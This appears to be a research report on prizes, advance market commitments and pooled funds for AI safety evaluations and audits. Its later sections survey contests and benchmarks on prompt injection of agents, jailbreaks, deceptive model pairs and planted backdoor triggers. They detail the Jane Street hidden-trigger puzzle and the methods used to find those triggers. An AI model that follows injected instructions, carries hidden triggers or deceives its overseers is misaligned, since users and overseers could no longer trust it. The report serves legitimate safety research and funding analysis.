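Commercial models improved even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals players must work out for themselves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for that model. Faisal reports that by December the best score under the organisers' standard conditions was 81.2%, while the best entry in the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56%. Some of the differences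 in scores reflect the software around the model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under standard conditions and 100% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves.

The companies could not win the prize with these models, because the rules require entrants to publish their code and run it offline. They may still have wanted the publicity. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes laboratories tuning their systems to the puzzles. The companies are a poor comparison group because the contest may have encouraged them too, just as the agricultural prizes seem to have influenced inventors who never entered.

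General progress can also help contestants indirectly. The rules let them build on other people's open-source software, and they can use commercial AI while preparing an entry. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a puzzle solver that contains no neural network, but they used Anthropic's Claude models to help with the code and research.

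The contest itself probably contributed most by making entrants share their methods. They must publish their code before they receive their official scores on the private puzzles, so the next year's entrants can build on the previous winner's code. Case and Danger combined their solver with the 2025 winner, NVARC, and scored 31.53%. IntuitionLabs lists NVARC alone at 27.64%, so combining the two solvers added about four percentage points if both figures refer to the same puzzles. Faisal also mentions a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Its makers trained it from scratch, so it did not inherit abilities from a larger model. Some of the progress therefore came from better methods for this kind of puzzle.

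The number of teams also rose nearly sixfold in 2026, partly because the organisers added the second contest, and the number of papers submitted rose from 90 to 708. More prize money may have helped, since the organisers offered $2 million in total, but participation hardly changed when they raised the top prize by $100,000 in 2025.

The computing limit encouraged cheap solutions. The 2025 winner cost about $0.20 per puzzle, compared with $1.90 for GPT-5.2 according to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, but it solved fewer than half as many puzzles. Even without the prize, companies would almost certainly have built AI that could solve these puzzles. They had less reason to publish a cheap version that anyone could run offline, and the prize may well have made one available sooner.

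### How much acceleration to assume

None of these studies estimates how much sooner an invention arrived because of a prize. But a sponsor can work out how much time a prize would have to save to break even. Suppose a contest costs $6 million, including the prize and the tests, and a better monitor is worth $1 million for each month it arrives early. The contest must then save six months on average. If there is a 50% chance that it makes no difference, it must save an average of a year in the cases where it does.

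A prize seems unlikely to save a year on an ability that companies are already racing to build, such as solving the ARC puzzles. It could more plausibly save a year on an interpretability tool that few companies would otherwise pay for, because the tool might take a long time to appear without a prize. The agricultural data give some reason to expect a prize to increase work on such a tool, especially if winning also helps to sell it. But farmers were ready to buy the agricultural machines, while a safety tool may have few customers.

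## Could a promise to buy create a market for AI evaluations?

A promise to buy could probably increase the supply of AI evaluations that auditors already know how to do. It seems less likely to produce new kinds of evaluation, and it could waste money unless somebody rejects poor evaluations. Most of the evidence comes from a $1.5 billion commitment for a childhood vaccine, which helped manufacturers expand production of vaccines they had nearly finished developing.

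### How the promise works

In an advance market commitment, a sponsor promises to add a fixed sum to the price of the first units of a product that meet a specification. An independent body decides which products qualify. In return, suppliers agree to cap the price of later units. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) traces the idea to a 2004 proposal for vaccines against diseases such as malaria, which mainly affect low-income countries.

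The sponsor pays nothing if no product qualifies. It also pays little if a product qualifies but nobody wants it, because users must pay part of the price.

The promise addresses what economists call the hold-up problem. Once a company has built a factory, it will accept any price that covers its running costs, since it cannot get the construction money back. Buyers know this and bargain hard. The company expects them to, so it builds a smaller factory or none at all. If the sponsor commits to a price before the company invests, buyers have less power to push the price down later.

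Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, found that the best design depends heavily on how close the product is to completion. The promise has to make the research worthwhile if years of it remain, but once the product is nearly ready, the promise mainly has to get companies to build enough capacity.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007, the World Health Organization estimated that it killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. Donors pledged $1.5 billion that year towards a vaccine: Italy $635 million, Britain $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the Gates Foundation $50 million each. Gavi, the alliance that helps low-income countries buy vaccines, launched the scheme in 2009.

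The World Bank held the money and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, ran the tenders. A committee checked each vaccine against a specification that included which strains it had to protect against. The WHO had already assessed each vaccine's quality, so the committee could work quickly. It accepted Pfizer's vaccine one day after the WHO did.

Each supplier promised to deliver a set number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. The donors expected demand to reach 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million was entitled to

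30/200 × $1.5 billion = $225 million

The company received this as an extra $3.50 a dose until the money ran out, so it earned $7 on each of its first 64 million doses and at most $3.50 on each of the other 236 million. Tying the subsidy to promised capacity mattered because, with a plain subsidy per dose, a single supplier could have collected the whole fund with a small factory. A bigger factory would only have brought in the money sooner.

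| Supplier | Doses promised per year | Subsidy | Price per dose without subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSK | 72 million | $540 million | $3.50, later $3.05 |
| Pfizer | 93 million | $697.5 million | $3.50, later $2.90 in four-dose vials |
| Serum Institute of India (from 2020) | About 10 million | $75 million | $2 |

According to Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* for 2019, purchases rose from 7 million doses in 2010 to 161 million in 2019. Across the 73 eligible countries, the share of children who received all three doses rose from 1% to 48% between 2010 and 2018. Precision Vaccinations' *Pneumococcal Vaccinations Decreased During 2020* (2021) reports that purchases fell to 139 million doses in 2020. They therefore never reached the 200 million that donors had planned for.

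The subsidy paid for only a small part of these vaccines. In 2019, UNICEF received $448 million to buy them, of which $74 million came from the donors' fund and the rest from Gavi's general budget. The scheme worked alongside a large buyer that was going to keep buying, but a sponsor of AI evaluations could not count on having such a buyer.

### More vaccine, but not a faster invention

Kremer and colleagues, who had helped design the scheme, report an estimate that the vaccines saved 700,000 lives. They caution that this does not measure the commitment's effect, because nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived, or at what price, without it. They make a rough comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus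 coverage did. At the slower rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

Two vaccines can differ in many ways besides how donors pay for them. Gavi's earlier *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* found that pneumococcal vaccine coverage was three to four times that of two comparison vaccines at the same stage, but it also credited a strong WHO recommendation and other programmes to speed up introduction. The advance market commitment probably increased supply, though by an uncertain amount.

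There is less reason to think the scheme sped up invention. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) objects that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that poor countries lacked it because of its price. That vaccine covered the strains common in rich countries, but vaccines for the strains in developing countries were already in late-stage trials when donors made their pledges, according to Kremer and colleagues. The Pharma Letter's *Gavi pneumonia vaccine pledge wins qualified support from MSF* (2020) describes the Pfizer and GSK vaccines as about to enter the market when the scheme launched. The final evaluation, which Gavi published after the scheme ended, found no evidence that the scheme had accelerated research on new vaccines, but found that it encouraged companies to put several doses in one vial, which cut costs and helped to increase supply.

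The Serum Institute's vaccine is the best candidate for an invention that the commitment encouraged. It won WHO approval in December 2019, ten years after the launch, but substantial grants had also helped fund its development.

Critics also think the donors paid too much. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020) points out that 82% of the money went to Pfizer and GSK, and that the designers had too little information about costs to negotiate a good price. It adds that shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one company would probably have taken less. But they calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse, because missing a vaccination does far more harm than overpaying for a dose. The 4% figure depends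 on what else the donors could have done with the savings.

Competition eventually brought the price down further. The Serum Institute now charges $1.55 a dose, according to Secure PCV Collaborators' *Historic Milestone*. Coverage in the 57 countries that Gavi now tracks reached 75% in 2024, mostly because India finished introducing the vaccine.

### Buying carbon removal before it is ready

Frontier, a company owned by the payments firm Stripe, applies the idea to a much less mature technology. It buys the permanent removal of carbon dioxide from the air for companies including Google and Anthropic. It launched in 2022 with nearly $1 billion, and in June 2026 its buyers added $915 million, bringing the total to $1.8 billion.

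Frontier could not write a specification as exact as the one for the vaccine. Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* lists criteria such as storage for more than 1,000 years and "a path to" costing less than $100 a ton. More than 60 outside experts help its staff judge which suppliers might meet these criteria. Frontier pays young companies small amounts in advance. It signs contracts with larger ones for future tons at an agreed price and pays only on delivery. This is closer to a mixture of grants and procurement than to an open offer to any qualifying supplier.

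Frontier had signed contracts worth $679 million for about 1.84 million tons of carbon removal by October 2026, an average of $370 a ton, according to its *Progress* page. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5%, and Frontier warns that some of the rest may never arrive. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) reports that the field has grown from about a dozen companies to hundreds. Over the same period, more than 350 other corporate buyers appeared and several governments passed laws to create demand, so Frontier's contribution is hard to separate from theirs.

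Frontier's experience with measurement is more directly relevant to AI. In 2022 there were no independent registries or protocols for verifying permanent carbon removal. Specialists developed them while Frontier was already buying. A sponsor of AI evaluations might likewise start buying before anyone has agreed on a full standard, as long as it has experts who can judge individual suppliers and can accept some failures.

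Frontier does not expect to support the industry forever. Under its new terms, every deal must have a credible route to long-term demand, such as regulation or government purchasing, by the time the contract ends.

### Who would buy AI evaluations

*Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) proposed that the British government spend £50 million on prizes, advance market commitments and similar payments for tools that make AI safer or easier to check. It also called for £10 million in early grants and a three-year plan for mandatory standards, since companies are reluctant to develop such tools while demand is weak and future rules are unclear. The paper cites a forecast by Juniper Ventures that the market would grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. Sales would have to more than double every year, and the forecast covers many products other than evaluations,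 including cybersecurity, so a sponsor should not rely on it.

AI developers are the most obvious customers for evaluations. Leading developers could easily pay for an audit, unlike the low-income countries that wanted the pneumococcal vaccine but could not afford it. But developers may not want an audit, and a subsidy would do little to persuade those who mainly worry about what the auditor might find.

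Independent auditors, however, face a version of the hold-up problem. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and they control access to them, so an auditor that has spent millions on specialised tools has to accept whatever fees and access these companies offer. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues suggest in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that government institutes negotiate access on the auditors' behalf. A promise to buy would need a similar arrangement, because money cannot help an auditor who can't examine the model.

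Regulation can make developers buy evaluations they would otherwise avoid. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). These rules give developers a strong reason to evaluate their models, but not necessarily to buy evaluations from outsiders. The code of practice that accompanies the Act requires independent assessment only in certain situations.

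The United States had no equivalent law by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress that would each set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also called for independent evaluators inside laboratories, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. If civil servants do this work, the bills could greatly increase the amount of evaluation but create little business for private auditors.

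Government institutes might buy evaluations for their own use. Thurnherr and colleagues think the institutes should fund outside groups to develop many tests of cyberattack and biological risks. They think the institutes should do the work themselves when it requires classified information, as it would for a test of detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons. Governments are also large customers for AI and could refuse to buy a model that no independent auditor has examined.

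Insurers want accurate evaluations because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. They could offer lower premiums to developers that pass a credible audit. But a serious AI failure could affect many customers at once, which makes it hard to insure, and developers have little need for insurance if courts would not hold them responsible. One of the US bills would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which could give insurers a bigger role.

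### A fund that developers pay into

If each developer pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to please the developer. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this with Arthur Andersen's work for Enron. The accounting firm audited the energy company's accounts while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud.

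They propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They cite spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, so each company would pay about $10 million to $50 million. Assessors would have to change companies after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

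This would make an auditor's income less dependent on the goodwill of the company it examines. Developers would still have some influence, because a voluntary fund depends on their continued contributions. A group of developers that disliked the fund's choices could leave or ask for softer rules. Legally required contributions would reduce that risk and stop some developers from leaving the cost to others.

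A pooled fund could pay for current work and, with steady income, also guarantee auditors a minimum number of contracts over several years, giving them a reason to invest in staff and tools. Philanthropic grants have filled part of the funding gap so far, but Koivula and Tlaie consider them too unpredictable to support that kind of commitment.

### One hundred audits

Suppose a sponsor sets aside $50 million to add $500,000 to the price of each of the first 100 audits that meet a standard. An auditor has to spend $4 million on tools and training. Each thorough audit then costs it $250,000. Developers will pay $300,000 per audit, and the auditor agrees not to charge more than that later.

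The subsidy raises an auditor's earnings from $50,000 to $550,000 per audit, which cuts the number of audits it needs to recover its investment from 80 to eight. The fund could help about a dozen auditors get started if no single firm takes most of the money. After the fund runs out, they would still earn $50,000 per audit, but most would probably close if regulations or insurers had not created enough demand by then.

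The sponsor also has to choose what standard the audits must meet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the company as a whole. The two highest are not yet feasible. At the top level, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. A promise to pay for audits at the second level would resemble the pneumococcal commitment because it would mainly expand capacity. A promise for the highest level would be more like the original malaria proposal, because auditors might need to do years of research first. A payment of $500,000 per audit is unlikely to cover that research.

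Established suppliers may also try to influence the standard. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies with a nearly finished product have a strong incentive to lobby for specifications that fit it and exclude their rivals. They suggest offering several commitments at once, some for nearly finished products and some for more distant goals.

A bigger danger is that the sponsor buys 100 poor audits. An auditor that skips the tools and does a superficial job for $50,000 would still collect $800,000, and over ten audits it would spend $6 million less than a thorough competitor. In the vaccine scheme, countries' contributions were meant to help screen out unwanted products. An AI developer's contribution gives no such protection, because a superficial audit may suit the developer. It would be better if part of the money came from somebody who suffers when an audit is wrong, such as an insurer.

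Checking audits is also harder than checking vaccines. Once the committee had approved a vaccine, every dose was essentially the same product, whereas each audit is a new piece of work on a model that may change within weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change.

The sponsor could have experts repeat some of the audits. Taking back the $500,000 bonus for poor work would not be enough, since an auditor would lose $5 million on ten audits after saving $6 million. Suppose instead that one exposed audit costs the auditor everything it earned under the scheme, which is $8 million for ten audits. The experts repeat two of the ten, chosen at random, and recognise superficial work 80% of the time. The auditor's expected loss is then

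(1 − 0.2²) × $8 million = $7.7 million

The expected loss is more than the firm saved by cutting corners, so cheating no longer pays. Repeating 20 of the 100 audits would cost about $5 million at $250,000 each. But if the experts recognised poor work only 40% of the time, the expected loss would fall to $5.1 million and cheating would pay again. The sponsor would also have to hold back much of the money until the checks were complete, because a small firm could not repay $8 million.

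### Why paying only for violations fails

A sponsor might prefer to pay auditors only when they catch a company doing something unsafe, much as a bug bounty pays for each fault, but this can fail. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how, using a game-theory model in which AI companies must submit to private regulators, whose work is similar to auditors'. Each regulator chooses whether to invest in good detection tools, and companies see its choice before deciding whether to behave safely.

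Investing in good tools costs the regulator 1 unit. With them it catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and without them it never does. Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay the regulator. A "bounty incentive" pays only for catching unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant incentive" pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back if the regulator misses unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2 units, their formulas give the regulator the following profits.

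| How companies behave | Bounty, good tools | Bounty, no tools | Vigilant, good tools | Vigilant, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator has good tools | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The top row shows the main result. Under the bounty scheme, a regulator that invests in its tools deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it has nothing to catch and loses money. Regulators then stop investing, and companies become unsafe again. Under the vigilant scheme, the regulator keeps its payment when companies behave safely, so it has a reason to maintain its tools.

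The other rows show where the vigilant scheme is weaker. If companies would be safe anyway, a regulator can save money by doing nothing, and unsafe behaviour may later return without anyone noticing. If companies are always unsafe, even a good regulator misses so much that it doesn't often keep its payment. In simulations, many but not all regulators invested in good tools when society needed them. A higher payment would persuade more of them to invest, but would also slow down some low-risk projects.

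The model simplifies the market to 50 companies and 50 regulators that learn by imitating whoever is doing well. The real market has far fewer leading developers, and they are likely to plan ahead. The problem with bounties should still arise whenever companies can tell how good an auditor is and adjust their behaviour. A sponsor could reduce this problem by occasionally giving auditors an AI model with a planted property, so that a good auditor has something to find even when companies behave well.

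The vigilant scheme also needs somebody to discover what the regulators missed, and in the model, the government always does. If it discovers only a share m of the failures, then in the top row investing is worthwhile only when m times the payment exceeds 1. A payment of 1.2 is enough if the government discovers more than 83% of failures. If it discovers half, the payment has to exceed 2. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Such a body would need its own experts and access to the AI models, so a government could not leave AI evaluation entirely to the market.

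## What have prizes for AI safety research produced so far?

Prizes have rewarded several useful AI safety tests, and governments and AI companies have used at least one of them. But little evidence suggests that prize money led anyone to build these tests. Contests to attack or examine a particular model are more likely to have prompted the work they rewarded, because nobody could start before the sponsor released the model. Most awards have been $50,000 or less, whereas funders have paid well over $1 million for a single benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models.

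| Contest | Money offered | Task | Entries | Awards | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center, 2022 | Up to $50,000 per proposal | Ways to make a model report what it knows | 197 | $274,000 in total | Ideas for further research |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–2023 | $250,000 | Tasks on which larger models do worse | About 100 | 11 third prizes of $5,000 | Public test sets |
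| MIT interpretability contest, 2023–2024 | $4,000 | Tools that reveal triggers planted in an image network | Four successful entries | One new record | A joint report on the methods |
| SafeBench, 2024–2025 | $250,000 | New safety benchmarks | Nearly 100 | Three of $50,000 and five of $20,000 | Two government institutes and Anthropic have used Cybench |
| UK evaluation bounty, 2024–2025 | About £3,000–£15,000 per task | Tests of dangerous abilities, and software for running agents | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
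| Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, 2025 | $171,800 | Attacks on 22 models | 1.8 million attempts | $171,800 | A benchmark made from the attacks |
| Martian prize, from December 2025 | $1 million, including grants | Better interpretability, mainly of models that write code | Unclear | Unclear | Too early to tell |
| Jane Street puzzle, 2026 | $50,000 | Find hidden triggers in three large models | About 100 | Three people solved one model | Public accounts of the methods |

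### The early contests

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, held its first contest in early 2022, seeking ways to make a model's answers reflect the information it holds, even when people cannot check those answers. It judged written proposals rather than working tools. Most entrants probably wrote their proposals because of the contest, since a few pages of argument take days rather than months. None of the proposals solved the problem. In 2026 the centre launched another prize contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, in which entrants predict a network's outputs from its weights.

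The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. It offered a grand prize of $100,000 and second prizes of $20,000, but the judges thought no entry deserved either, so they gave only third prizes. The 11 winning tasks became public test sets. Google researchers soon tried them on a larger model, which did better than mid-sized models on more than half of them, so many of the weaknesses the contest found were limited to the model sizes it covered.

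A much smaller contest tested interpretability tools directly. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* offered $4,000 and authorship of a follow-up report for beating a record at finding planted triggers. A hundred people used each tool's output to answer 12 multiple-choice questions with eight options each. Guessing would score 12.5%, and the best existing method had reached 49%. One of the four successful entries set a new record with a fine-tuned version of an existing technique. Authorship may well have mattered more to academics than the money.

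### SafeBench rewarded work already in progress

The Center for AI Safety opened SafeBench, a prize competition funded by Schmidt Sciences, on 25 March 2024 (*$250K in Prizes*). Teams had 11 months to submit a benchmark on robustness to attack, monitoring, alignment or safety applications. They could submit a finished paper if they had published it after the launch. They had to make their code and data public by default, though the centre would consider exceptions for dangerous material.

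The results appeared in the Center for AI Safety newsletter *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. The judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy it was to score. The three first prizes went to Cybench, which tests hacking ability; AgentDojo, which tests whether AI agents follow malicious instructions hidden in the data they read; and BackdoorLLM, which compares ways of planting hidden triggers in language models.

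The five second-prize winners covered a wide range of risks. CVE-Bench uses 40 critical security flaws in real web applications, and BioLP-bench tests whether models can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. JailBreakV tests whether tricks that defeat a text model's safeguards also work on models that accept images. The Situational Awareness Dataset has more than 13,000 questions that test models on facts about themselves and their circumstances. Poser is probably the most useful of the five for makers of interpretability tools. It has 324 pairs of models, one well behaved and the other deceptive, and a tool has to tell the two apart using only their internal workings.

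Cybench has the best record of use and the best evidence of where its funding came from. To build it, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) took 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions and rated each by how long the fastest human team had needed to solve it. The hardest had taken 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without hints, none of the eight models they tested could solve a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. Models have since improved so much that the tasks probably no longer separate the best ones, but in 2024 the ratings gave developers and governments an objective way to compare models with human experts.

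The prize is unlikely to have caused this work. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $2,937,000, 59 times the size of the prize, to Stanford University for a benchmark of AI agents' cybersecurity abilities, led by Percy Liang. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* dates the award to July 2024. The Cybench paper, published the next month, acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy. Liang was one of the professors who guided the project, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*, so the grant almost certainly supported Cybench.

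SafeBench opened five months before the paper appeared, so the team could have had the competition in mind. But Andy Zhang, the lead author, told Stanford Law School that the team wanted from the beginning to make something others would adopt. The rule about publishing code probably made no difference either. The paper's stated reasons for releasing everything include reproducibility and policymakers' need for better evidence.

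Cybench had its main users before the award. US AISI (2024), the UK institute's American counterpart, used the benchmark to test OpenAI's o1 four months before the judges announced the winners. The UK institute and Anthropic were also using it by the time of the award.

At least two other winners were well under way when SafeBench opened. Invariant Labs built AgentDojo with the university ETH Zurich, released it in 2024 and presented it at a major machine learning conference that year. JailBreakV appeared online in early April 2024, less than two weeks after SafeBench opened. Its makers could hardly have planned the project, collected 28,000 test cases and written a paper in that time.

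SafeBench therefore worked much like a recognition prize, although the sponsor announced it in advance. Such a contest can still help by directing attention to good work. The evidence does not cover all eight winners, and SafeBench may also have prompted some of the 90 or so losing entries, which nobody seems to have studied.

### Paying for tests to order

In late 2024, the UK AI Security Institute offered bounties for tests of whether a model can act independently in dangerous ways, for example by copying itself across the internet. The program fell between a prize and a contract. Applicants first submitted a design. If the institute approved it, they received £2,000 for computing, along with regular feedback while they built the test. The institute paid the bounty only if the finished test met its criteria.

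The institute expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development time, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task. At those rates, the payment covers between 15 and 150 hours of work, which is enough for a skilled person to write one good task but not for a team to develop a new method of measurement. Applicants took less risk than they would in an open prize, because the institute promised to tell them as early as possible how likely they were to be paid.

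Most of the new tests written for the bounty probably would not have been written without it. Applicants had to follow the institute's standard and template, and they did most of the work after the institute had approved their design. This is less true of the scaffolding that the institute also wanted, since it offered to buy or license existing software. More people applied than the institute had expected, and it extended the deadline by two weeks. It is unclear how many tests the institute bought or whether it still uses them.

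In spring 2025, the AI Security Institute released RepliBench, a set of tests for the component skills of self-replication, such as setting up copies of an agent across a network of machines. Self-replication had been the main example in the bounty's call for entries. RepliBench may include some work from the bounty, but the institute had its own staff and an interest in the subject, so it could have built the tests without it.

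The institute's contest with the security company Gray Swan in March and April 2025 had a clearer effect. Entrants tried to make AI agents break their rules. The organisers hid the models' names and released the target behaviours in four waves, so entrants could prepare little beforehand. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successful attacks, or less than $3 of prize money for each. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the organisers then built a benchmark from the attacks, and every agent they tested failed it almost completely. The entries themselves were useful in this contest, but an interpretability contest can't easily copy this, because thousands of half-working tools are much less useful than thousands of attacks.

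### Martian's million dollars

Martian, a company that works on interpretability, announced a $1 million prize in December 2025 for research on four problems. It thinks that most current methods do not generalise to new cases, do not help engineers, explain only a small part of what a model does, and do not scale to the largest models. As an example of methods not helping engineers, it cites a Google DeepMind study of sparse autoencoders, a popular method for splitting a model's internal activity into recognisable features. The autoencoders did worse at a safety-related classification task than a linear probe, a very simple classifier trained on the same internal activity.

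Martian therefore wants new methods to compete with simple alternatives, not only with other interpretability methods. It would also like benchmarks with ground truth, such as models with implanted secrets for a tool to recover, and checks that fixing one behaviour does not break others. It prefers research on models that write code, because people can run a program, follow each step and test whether the result is correct.

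The prize's judges assess how much progress each paper could make on the four problems, not whether it meets a fixed target. This protects the sponsor if researchers abandon a particular technique, but entrants can't know in advance what will win. The $1 million covers grants for promising ideas as well as awards for finished work, so only part of it is prize money in the usual sense.

Applications closed on 1 February 2026, about two months after the announcement. Few teams could start and finish a serious interpretability project in that time, so awards for finished work would mostly go to research that began before the announcement. The grants are more likely to lead to new research. It is unclear whether Martian has paid out any of the money.

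### Hidden triggers that almost nobody found

The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set a puzzle that was much closer to a traditional inducement prize, with a purse of $50,000, according to Delaney. In February 2026, entrants received three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. Each version behaved normally unless the user's message contained a secret trigger. Entrants could prompt the models and read their internal activity over the internet, or download the weights. A smaller model served as a warm-up.

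Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May. About 15 of roughly 100 entrants found the warm-up trigger, the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in words. Three solved the first large model. Its trigger was a starting position in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid of live and dead cells, and the model worked out the next position in response. Nobody fully identified the trigger in either of the other two large models.

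One useful method was to exaggerate whatever the extra training had changed. If W stands for the weights of the original model and B for those of the altered one, the exaggerated model has weights

W + α(B − W)

An α of 1 gives the altered model. Larger values push the weights further in the same direction, so the hidden behaviour may appear even without the trigger. zxsimon tried this on the warm-up model in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, and the model began to recite the golden ratio. A standard search technique then found inputs that produced the recital, most of them related to pi.

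The same approach failed on the large models. zxsimon and a friend suspected that the first model's hidden behaviour was to repeat "ODE" endlessly. Two control experiments made them more confident, but the answer was the Game of Life. An entrant can evidently reproduce a strange behaviour and check it against controls, yet still miss the planted one.

All the answers in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) were wrong, although Kruger claimed to have solved all three models after six weeks of evenings and weekends and more than 5,000 recorded tests. Another user also called the solution complete. Kruger had noticed that certain system prompts made the models agree to repeat "I hate you" a hundred times, and took this as proof of a trigger, but the models simply tended to comply with requests in general. A comparison of the first model's weights had pointed to full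 stops and the letter O, the characters that make up the game board, but Kruger dismissed them as noise.

tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, was more cautious and changed one detail of a prompt at a time. With "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt, the first model wrote less secure code for checking passwords, and with 2026 it did not. This would be an alarming find in a real audit, but it was not what Jane Street had planted. The sponsor could reject such answers only because it knew the right one.

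The contest caused this work, since nobody could have studied these models before February. It mostly led people to try existing methods, which produced better evidence about which ones work rather than a finished tool. That evidence is useful, but exaggerating or comparing weights requires both the altered model and the original, and an outside auditor may have neither. Jane Street may also have run the contest to find recruits. It wrote of an earlier puzzle that anyone able to solve it would have a decent chance of fitting in at the firm.

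Such a contest costs more than the prize money. According to zxsimon, the organisers apparently used 20,000 GPU hours to plant the triggers, which would cost $40,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour, nearly as much as the $50,000 prize. Entrants also put in a lot of work. If 100 people each spent 40 hours, the sponsor would have received about two years of full-time work for the prize money.

### What grants pay for

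Grant programmes offer much more money than prizes. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round of the Alignment Project, whose backers include governments, charities and AI companies. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If the project's whole £27 million went to those 60, the average grant would be £450,000, but some of the money may be for the further rounds the programme has planned.

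About 7.5% of applicants won a grant, close to the roughly 8% of entrants who won a SafeBench prize. But unsuccessful grant applicants lost only the time they spent on a proposal, and most did not have to write a full one, while unsuccessful SafeBench teams had already built a benchmark. That was a lot of lost work for any team that built its benchmark just for the contest. Teams that would have built one anyway lost little by entering, which may be why so many entered for so little money.

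The Alignment Project covers work ranging from economic theory to more predictable training methods, and is not mainly for measurement tools. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* is a closer comparison because it is for work on detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in AI models. It offers $300,000 to $1 million for one to three years of work, along with computing and help from software engineers. Schmidt Sciences also paid for SafeBench, and its smallest interpretability grant is larger than SafeBench's total prize money.

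Grants can also pay for work that would have happened without them. For example, the Alignment Project funded LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for an AI design that was already central to its plans. A grant can still let such a group hire people or run larger experiments, while a prize that arrives after the work is finished can only help with the next project.

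### Prizes are small compared with costs

The grants for benchmarks give a rough idea of what serious tools cost. Besides the $2.9 million for Stanford, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,721,079 over two years for a similar cybersecurity benchmark at the University of Maryland. These grants may well pay for more than one benchmark, so they are closer to a research team's budget than to the price of a single test. Cybench alone credits at least 25 people, who would each get at most $2,000 if they shared the $50,000 equally.

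Even a team certain to win a first prize at SafeBench would have lost money if its benchmark cost more than $50,000. If a sponsor wanted five equally matched teams to each spend $1.7 million, roughly the Maryland budget, and one was sure to win, the prize would have to be at least $8.5 million for the teams to break even on average. That is 34 times SafeBench's total prize money, and it ignores the cost of waiting to be paid.

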